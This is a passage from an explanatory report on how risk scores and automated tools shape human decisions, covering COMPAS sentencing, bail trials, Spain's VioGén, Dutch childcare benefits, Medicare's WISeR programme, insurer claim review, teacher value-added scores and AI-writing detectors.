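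In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin recounted that only probation and parole departments used risk assessment tools at first, and that the tools spread to sentencing as states looked for ways to reduce reoffending. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. It also attached the results to the presentence reports that judges read before choosing a sentence. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* quotes a corrections official who in 2012 called the system a "giant correctional pinball machine", with scores available at every decision point. In 2016, Wisconsin still hadn't completed a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending among its own offenders.

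In February 2013, a Wisconsin judge named James Babler sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for future violence, and Babler, who called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", gave him two years in state prison. Zilly's public defender appealed and called Brennan, who testified that he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing. He had "wanted to stay away from the courts", but "gradually softened" because courts make so many important decisions. He still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. Babler cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score.

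The company also promoted the new use. Northpointe's *Connecting the Dots* (2015) is a white paper about supporting sentencing decisions, and *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published under the company's later brand, equivant, announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. For most scoring tools, there is less direct evidence that the vendor encouraged a wider role. But Wisconsin judges were already using the scores, so these documents don't show that the company started the change.

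The new use also makes the tool's mistakes more serious. Among people in Broward County, Florida, who were not charged with a new crime within two years, ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Whichever measure of fairness is right, a false positive may lead to a few unnecessary appointments when a probation officer is planning treatment, but it can lead to months in prison when a judge is choosing a sentence.

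### What the Loomis decision allowed

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. In 2013 Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He said the assessment suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend", and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

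Rosenberg's *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015) argued that even considering the COMPAS assessment at sentencing violated Loomis's right to due process. Northpointe kept its formula secret, so Loomis couldn't check how it had produced his scores. He also objected that COMPAS based his scores on the behaviour of a group and took his gender into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in July 2016 but limited how judges could use COMPAS. They may treat a score as one factor in deciding whether to divert a low-risk person from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what conditions to set for that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give, and it can't be the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

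The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and to caution judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The reports also had to state that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population and that its developers had intended it for corrections decisions, not sentencing.

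These limits are hard to apply. The court let the score contribute to deciding whether a defendant can live safely in the community, but barred it from determining whether he goes to prison. For someone in Loomis's position, a finding that he can't live safely in the community largely settles that he will go to prison. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But if a judge weighs a score along with everything else, it will sometimes tip a close case, and the defendant will receive a longer sentence because of it.

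### Whether the warnings could limit reliance

Loomis's own case suggests that warnings may have little effect. His presentence report already contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

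The Supreme Court concluded that Horne had given COMPAS little or no weight, partly because he later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Babler had said that he would have sentenced Zilly differently without the score. Both judges may have been sincere, but neither could check his claim by sentencing the same person again without having seen it. An appeal court that accepts such statements is therefore enforcing a limit on the score's influence without measuring that influence.

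The requirement for independent reasons has a similar weakness. Horne said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his other findings, including Loomis's criminal history. But COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so a score that matches the view of a judge who has read the same record is weaker corroboration than it seems.

The cautions also don't specify how far a judge should discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the decision, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. A trial judge with a page of general cautions is unlikely to understand the tool better than the state's highest court did. A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review argued that the warnings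 don't convey how serious the problems are, and that judges are under pressure to use the tools anyway.

In the flight experiment described earlier, students often followed a computer aid they knew was imperfect, so a general caution probably has a limited effect. The field studies below tested scores and recommendations, not warnings, so they don't show how much effect the Wisconsin cautions had.

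### Trials that hid the score from judges

Two randomised trials have used the method suggested earlier, hiding a score in some cases to measure its influence. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A local formula then turns these predictions into a bail recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only when the case number ended in an even digit, which nobody could manipulate. In the early data, which covered 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group, or about three-quarters of the group, so the PSA seemed to have almost no effect on average.

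But seeing the PSA made the judge harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in that average. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (margin of error about ±4 points).

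The second trial took place in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table shows the release rates implied by the published figures from both trials. "Released" means the judge didn't require cash bail.

| Trial and PSA recommendation | Released, PSA hidden | Released, PSA shown |
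|---|---|---|
| Dane County, release recommended | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, cash bail recommended | 57% | 48% |
| Utah, release recommended | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, release not recommended | 15% | 16% |

The recommendations had the most effect where they went against local habits. Dane County's judge usually released people, and a recommendation for cash bail raised its use by about 8 percentage points. Utah's judges usually demanded cash, and a recommendation to release raised the release rate by about 8 points. The Utah judges still required cash from most people for whom the PSA recommended release.

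When the Dane County judge did not see the recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the judge's decisions still matched 70% of them, so the PSA probably did not cause most of the agreement in cases where the judge did see them.

Seeing the PSA did not make the Dane County judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it automatically would have been worse, particularly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The New York bail study described earlier tested a different and more complex algorithm, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

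*Triage Score* raises a more basic problem, which also affected the kindergarten test described earlier. The PSA predicts what someone will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know how bail would change what they do. Some high-risk people would commit a new crime whether or not they had to pay bail, and bail might make others more likely to offend, for instance if they lost their job because they were in jail.

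Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign that judges rely on them too much. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration, although more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The two trials fit this conclusion on average, but an 8-point change still matters to the people it affects. The size of the effect may also depend on the judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases and examined how much those biases would change the measured effect.

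### Defaults and required reasons

Kentucky's 2011 policy made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges became much more lenient. In one check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so they learned nothing new from the score, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

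Albright cites two other studies that suggest recommendations affect decisions. In one, release rates fell by half after US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their detention tool, although the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time. In the other, an older study of sentencing guidelines, researchers found cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low.

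But the effect of a default can fade. Megan Stevenson studied the same Kentucky policy in 2018 using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges set bail very differently under the policy, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and both changes shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose. Stevenson and Albright measured different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings. A judge who drops a bail requirement that the defendant would have paid anyway has made a more lenient decision, but the number of people released stays the same.

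The policy's effects also varied across the state. Before it began, courts were about 8 percentage points more likely to detain rural defendants than urban or suburban ones, according to Stevenson's figures in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Judges in rural, mostly white areas then increased releases more than judges elsewhere, so white defendants benefited more statewide, even though every judge had the same rule.

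There is much less evidence about the effect of requiring judges to give reasons. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for departing from the default, so Albright's estimate can't separate the effect of this requirement from that of the recommendation. A few words were enough, which may be one reason judges could drift back so easily. Of the features these studies examined, a default attached to the score has the best evidence of changing decisions. Simply showing the score has a smaller effect.

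### When judges depart from the score

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. ProPublica reports that judges using it sent nearly half of those defendants to alternatives to prison in 2014. That figure can't show how many would have avoided prison without the score.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentencing before and after the tool was introduced. Their results, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), show that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants even when their scores were high, and they used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the changes in sentencing reduced reoffending.

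Judges who were lenient towards young people probably understood the tool. Youth predicts reoffending, so it raises the score, but many judges also think that a young person deserves a lighter punishment, and the score addressed only one of their purposes in sentencing. Strict adherence to the tool would have lowered incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. It would also have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges also departed from the tool in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences.

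Angelova and colleagues tested how well bail judges did when they departed from an algorithm's recommendations. In the large mid-Atlantic city they studied, release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so judges were clearly paying attention to it. But they also overrode it often, for both low- and high-risk defendants.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more missed court dates and new arrests, even if she predicts risk well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. Like the New York researchers, they used differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

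That average includes the 10% of judges whose overrides beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker judges on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement but otherwise had similar backgrounds and experience, so a court couldn't easily have picked them out in advance.

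These results make it hard to classify the scores as either advice or decisions. A recommendation can change the outcome for one defendant and have no effect on another with the same score, because different judges hear their cases. Forcing every judge to comply would have improved most decisions in Angelova's city but made the best judges' decisions worse. It would also have required Virginia's judges to give up aims that the score didn't measure. But if each judge is free to choose, the score's authority varies between courtrooms, and a defendant can't know how much weight her judge will give it.

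### VioGén and police protection

Spain's police use a score with a stronger default than any of these court tools. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, officers answer questions about the case in VioGén, which the Interior Ministry launched in 2007. For most of its history, VioGén assigned each case one of five risk levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines the protection police must provide, from occasional contact to round-the-clock guarding. It also sets the deadline for the next assessment, which is 72 hours for extreme risk and a week for high risk.

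Officers can raise the risk level but can't lower it. This makes sense if the ministry considers a missed danger worse than an unnecessary visit. In an external audit published in 2022, the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, found that officers left the level unchanged in about 95% of cases. It concluded that a system meant to support officers' judgment was working almost automatically.

The 95% figure alone can't establish that, because officers might have chosen the same levels themselves. But they have an incentive to leave the level alone, since raising it commits a busy unit to more work, while accepting it has no immediate downside for the officer. A trial like the ones in Dane County and Utah could measure the score's influence, perhaps by having officers record their own rating before they see VioGén's.

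The ministry didn't give Eticas access to the system's data, so the audit relied on public figures and on interviews with women and lawyers. In 2024 the New York Times reported a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them (56%) as being at low or negligible risk. About 83% of women with active cases had those ratings. If the two figures are roughly comparable, women at the higher levels made up about 17% of cases but 44% of deaths. The score therefore contained some information about who was in danger, but far too little to justify treating a low rating as a sign of safety.

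The Interior Ministry defends VioGén as a consistent way to allocate limited protection, and says that officers can raise the level when they see other signs of danger. VioGén has set protection levels from the start, so that use isn't function creep. But police also send the risk assessment to judges deciding whether to issue restraining orders, and a low rating can count against a woman there too.

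In 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the state to compensate the family of a woman whose husband killed her in 2016 after police rated her risk as "unappreciated". The court held that officers should have done more to protect her, whatever the questionnaire's result. In 2025 the ministry launched a new version of VioGén without the "unappreciated" level, so every woman who reports violence now starts with at least a low risk rating and the protection that comes with it.

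## Assessment and fraud tools in welfare and health care

A benefits agency or health insurer makes far more decisions than a court does, and the official or doctor who signs each one often has much less time for it than a judge does. In all five cases below, a person signs the decision or is supposed to, so the dispute is about how much that person actually decides.

### Dutch childcare benefits

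The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013 it began using a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Formally, the model was used only to select applications for checking, and an official made every decision.

Selection could harm parents before anyone had found a mistake. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how parents could lose their payments during an investigation, and how officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Officials therefore had to search the file for a fault without knowing what it might be. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who received €10,000 in a year and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share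 could owe back the full €10,000.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had also treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The tax authority needed to know whether a foreign parent lived in the country lawfully, since that affects entitlement, but the regulator held that this didn't justify using nationality to predict errors. It called the practice unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

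The authority also kept a list of fraud signals, known as FSV, with about 270,000 people on it. An entry could record an unproven suspicion, yet someone could lose a payment plan or help with debts because of it. The regulator fined the authority a further €3.7 million for the list in 2022.

Many of the worst-affected parents came under suspicion without the model being involved, so an algorithm cannot explain the whole scandal. A special team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' customers. According to the parliamentary committee that examined the scandal in 2020, staff assumed that 80% of the parents in such a group were fraudulent and 20% were innocent. This guess at the base rate left every parent in the group to prove their innocence.

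In its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The tax authority could say in its defence that officials decided each case and that the courts had approved its approach. The country's highest administrative court had upheld full repayment for small faults until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

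### nH Predict

The US insurer UnitedHealth owns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The tool compares the patient with records of about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth describes the estimate as a guide for planning care. In a class action filed in 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients allege that the company used the estimate to decide when to stop paying, even when the patient's doctors wanted the patient to stay.

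The health news site STAT reported that year that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for an estimate of 20 days. Forecasts of recovery are surely not that precise, and even a very good forecast should not be used as a limit. If the tool estimated the typical stay perfectly, about half of patients would still need longer. That does no harm when a hospital uses the estimate to plan its beds, but an insurer that stopped paying on the estimated day would cut off about half of its patients too early.

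UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and a doctor working for the insurer signs the refusals.

The plaintiffs say that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. They present this as the tool's error rate, but it isn't, because they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 would be appealed and about 180 of those appeals would succeed, which shows little about the other 99,800. High reversal rates are also common among Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to government-run Medicare. The research group KFF found that in 2024 patients and doctors appealed only about one in ten of these plans' refusals and won about four in five of those appeals. The 90% figure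 is therefore weak evidence about nH Predict in particular, though it does suggest that the first doctor's signature wasn't a very careful check.

A 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations provides better evidence that something changed at UnitedHealth. The company's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review. The timing fits the allegation, but the effect of nH Predict can't be separated from that of other changes.

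No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would decide coverage. The case then moved to discovery, and a 2026 order governs what evidence the parties have to hand over. The most useful records would show how often the company's doctors approved care beyond the estimate and what happened to staff who let stays exceed it.

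### Cigna's batch review

Another insurer, Cigna, uses a system called PxDx on bills for treatment patients have already had. The system compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of tests and procedures Cigna will pay for. If they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents it obtained, they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

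Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost care. It also said that the refusals don't deny anyone care, since patients have already been treated. Both points may be correct, but neither shows what a doctor can judge in 1.2 seconds. A patient whose insurer refuses a bill may also have to pay it herself. A class action over the system is pending in California, where a federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2025 without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

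Cigna's PxDx system apparently drifted little from its original purpose. A former Cigna official who helped devise it told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had reviewed and approved the idea. If the reporting is accurate, the system was designed from the beginning to deny claims when the procedure didn't match the diagnosis, with a doctor signing the denials.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

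Original Medicare, the government-run insurance for older and some disabled Americans, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 it began reviewing 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, in six states under a programme called WISeR. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state to carry out the reviews with the help of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the programme could affect up to 6.4 million people.

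A doctor in one of those states can ask for approval before treating a patient. If the company says no, the contractor that handles Medicare's payments must refuse any later claim. She can instead treat the patient first and submit the bill, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. A legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both routes (Congressional Record, 2026). Before WISeR, prepayment reviews covered only a small share of claims.

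GAO concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, because the contractors have to follow the companies' determinations. The health department had argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and didn't change what Medicare covers. GAO disagreed and found that the department should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. It also said the programme's eventual effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

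CMS therefore announced WISeR as a one-way gate, like the one for Norwegian family immigration. The software may approve a request by itself, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* promises that a clinician with relevant expertise will review every refusal. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a defence by the company that handles Washington State, also says that AI can approve a request but can't refuse one. Whether clinicians really review the refusals is still an open question.

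That safeguard is weaker than it sounds. If the software approves every request it can, a clinician knows that it didn't approve any of the requests she receives. Each one is in effect flagged, even if she sees no recommendation. She also works for the company, as a CMS fact sheet confirms, and the company earns money when she refuses a request.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how companies are paid for reviewing treatment requests. For each refused request that qualifies, the company receives a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment, adjusted for the accuracy and timeliness of its decisions. It receives nothing if the doctor resubmits the request and it is approved, or if an appeal succeeds. It receives at most one payment per patient for each service and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment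 or expel a company.

How well this works depends on how many wrong refusals go unchallenged. EFF reports that the companies receive up to 20% of the savings and that, according to a CMS guide, low quality scores cut their payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a treatment costs $2,000 and a company earns $400 for refusing it. With 1,000 correct refusals, the company earns $400,000. If it adds 200 wrong refusals that stand, and CMS cuts its rate by 10%, it earns 1,200 × $360, or $432,000. It earns more despite the largest quality penalty, unless CMS catches the pattern and uses its stronger powers. Unlimited resubmission should make unchallenged errors rarer here than in Medicare Advantage, although a doctor's office has to find the time to resubmit.

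### What the WISeR records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the programme and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes a further release of more than 800 pages in October.

The evidence of delays is strong. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request in the September records had waited 83 days. The October records include letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies, as Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS also learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes, while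 the Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late start.

Ohio's company, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready. EFF found that the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This meant patients didn't have to wait for the software to be finished, but Ohio doctors still complained in March of long delays and patients in pain.

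Accounts of waiting times in Washington conflict. Virtix says its average response time peaked at nearly nine days and fell to about half a day by the eleventh week. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's medical system, dated 20 April, in which approvals took 15 to 20 days, compared with one to three days before WISeR. The two may have measured from different starting points, since requests that go through a payment contractor take longer and a refused request may need several attempts. CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

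The number of refusals is less certain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months, but *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 by two companies from the same release. Nobody has publicly reconciled the figures. EFF also found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved, and CMS told the company in March that its "denial patterns" raised questions. A high refusal rate could mean that the company is wrongly refusing care, doctors are sending incomplete paperwork, or these services are overused, which is CMS's reason for choosing them.

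The only public hint about what the reviewers do comes from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there are approved on first submission and 84% after a doctor's review. If both figures cover the same requests, doctors approve 22 of every 38 that didn't pass at first, or 58%. Such a high override rate would be hard to reconcile with rubber-stamping, but some of the change may come from documents that were missing the first time. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* instead presents the two figures as a comparison between the AI's decisions and those of human reviewers. The Texas reviewers also work for a different company from the ones in Washington or New Jersey, so even if they are thorough, the others may not be.

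CMS could settle much of this by publishing how long clinicians spend on each file and how often they approve requests that the software did not. It could also send a random sample of refused requests, mixed with approved ones, to independent doctors who don't know which were refused. Its regular audits may already provide some of that information.

CMS's public defence is still its general statement that licensed clinicians decide every refusal. *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (Dispute Index, 2026) presents that statement alongside EFF's question of whether those clinicians have the time and authority to disagree. The statement predates the October records, so it doesn't address them. Officials also argue that prior approval helps reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients quoted in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in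 Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) call the trial "horrendous". Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care. The letters do show CMS supervising the companies, mostly over missed deadlines and missing paperwork, which are easier to detect than a careless medical judgment.

### Australia's I-CAN assessment

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for disabled people, and the government plans to base their budgets on an assessment called I-CAN. Researchers developed I-CAN in the 2000s to describe people's needs and help plan their support. A trained assessor interviews the person and rates how much support she needs in different areas of her life, and these ratings will feed into the calculation of her budget.

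Parliament amended the scheme's law in 2024 so that rules would set the method for turning a needs assessment into a budget, and the agency that runs the scheme announced in 2025 that it had chosen I-CAN. An agency official will still approve each budget, but the Guardian reported in December 2025, citing an internal briefing, that staff would have no discretion to change the calculated amount.

The agency argues that a free, standard assessment will make budgets more consistent and spare people from collecting expensive specialist reports. This is a serious argument, since budgets that depend on such reports favour people who can afford good ones.

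Critics dispute the evidence for I-CAN, which the government calls the gold standard. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports on a Senate submission by an independent researcher who questions the scientific basis of the tool's sixth version. Weisenberger writes that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool for setting the budgets of 800,000 people, and that it may legally be a medical device, although nobody has asked the medicines regulator to approve it.

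Both sides could be partly right, because a well-conducted interview can still lead to a poor budget. Suppose two people get the same rating for help with meals, but one lives with parents who cook and the other lives alone. The ratings may be accurate, yet the two need different amounts of paid support. The agency would have to test whether the calculation accounts for such differences, for example by comparing its budgets with individual plans drawn up by experienced staff. Studies showing that two assessors give the same person similar ratings don't test the budget calculation.

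### Which cases are function creep

| Case | Declared role of the tool | Role in practice | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Select applications for checking | Selection could stop payments and mark parents as suspects | Benefits official |
| nH Predict | Help plan care after hospital | Allegedly a limit on paid care | Insurer's doctor |
| Cigna's PxDx | Sort routine bills | Near-automatic refusal, according to ProPublica | Insurer's doctor |
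| WISeR | Approve requests or leave them for a clinician | As declared, but the quality of review is disputed | Company's clinician |
| I-CAN | Describe support needs, and in future set budgets | Budget use still planned | Agency official |

The Dutch model comes closest to function creep in the strict sense. The authority kept describing it as a way to choose files even as being chosen came to have serious consequences for parents, and nobody acknowledged the change. The full repayment rule was unjust and did at least as much damage, but it was not function creep because it was an openly applied reading of the law. nH Predict would be a clear case if the plaintiffs prove that a planning forecast became a limit on care. Robodebt differs because officials concealed the change from the ministers who approved it.

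Cigna's system and WISeR are poor examples of function creep, because both were used in payment decisions from the start. I-CAN's role is changing, but publicly and through legislation, so the objection is that the evidence may not support the new use. A rule against undeclared changes of purpose would not address any of the three cases.

Because CMS announced WISeR, senators could ask GAO to examine it and could try to repeal it, though the repeal failed in July by 46 votes to 50. A temporary spending law funds the programme until 11 December 2026, when its expiry will give opponents another chance.

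Function creep could also begin later in WISeR. CMS defends the current list of services partly by saying that they aren't urgent and have published coverage criteria. But EFF found an internal planning document from June 2025 that lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and drugs without public criteria as possible additions. A three-day wait is a nuisance for most back injections but could be dangerous for someone who needs an air ambulance. Without published criteria, clinicians would have little to check the software's output against.

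## AI graders and detectors that decide about people

People may struggle to disprove a bad score from an AI grader or detector, because these tools score qualities that are hard to establish in any other way. A teacher whom software rates as ineffective, or a student accused of having AI write her essay, often has no evidence as decisive as the payslip a benefits claimant can produce when accused of hiding income.

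### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers partly with a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher improved her pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings.

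Houston's school district had used value-added scores to award bonuses since 2007. In 2012 it made poor value-added data a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals on whether the district met that goal. Over the next few years it removed 20% to 25% of those teachers each year.

Some average teachers will score below a cutoff of −2 by chance. If 4,000 teachers all had exactly average effects on their pupils, and the errors in their scores followed a bell curve, about 91 would score below −2 in a given year.

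The district said it never dismissed anyone on the score alone, and that a hearing officer was free to disregard it. Judge Stephen Smith wrote that this "beggars belief", given the district's targets. The teachers also alleged that the district pressed supervisors to align their classroom observation ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied this, but if it did happen, the observations were no longer evidence independent of the scores.

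Teachers couldn't check their scores. SAS kept its method secret, the district didn't audit the results, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them even with more access than any teacher had. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a single teacher's score, because that meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

In May 2017 Smith let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. But he rejected their claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use, since the US Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

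The two sides settled that October. The teachers' union AFT said the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. Education Week (2017) reported that unions had filed more than a dozen similar lawsuits around the country.

### AI detectors in misconduct cases

AI detectors look for stylistic patterns that distinguish text by language models from text by people. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) explain in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that the detector GPTZero estimates the probability that a document is human-written, AI-written or mixed, then picks the most likely category and adds a confidence level. Turnitin, which many universities use, reports the percentage of an essay's ordinary prose that it classifies as likely to be AI-generated.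 A score of 100% is easy to misread as certainty that the student cheated.

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* warns that the company's AI detector makes mistakes and that universities shouldn't use it as the sole basis for action against a student. Turnitin hides scores from 1% to 19% because false positives are more common in that range. Students see the report only if their instructor shares it. Another Turnitin guide, *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?*, recommends using the score to start a conversation.

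Many universities have similar rules. For example, the University of Melbourne tells staff in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* that a high score isn't proof of misconduct. But its student union told the student magazine Farrago that many allegations in 2023 were based on the score alone, although training and new policies had since improved matters. The Australian Catholic University told reporters that it dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin was the only evidence (RNZ, 2025). This safeguard therefore applied only after staff had referred the student.

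A detector's flag can also become a finding of misconduct by default. In 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero for an essay that Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. He denied that AI had written it. His professor reported him, expecting the university to decide for itself whether he was responsible, but it sent Newby a notice that he had broken the rules. The professor then told him that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The official who had issued the notice rejected Newby's appeal. The penalty was only a plagiarism workshop, but the violation stayed on his record.

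A state court annulled the finding in January 2026. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and that the university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice and a meaningful appeal. The university had also ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written. The judge didn't rule on Turnitin's accuracy. The other detectors' results may not be strong evidence of innocence.

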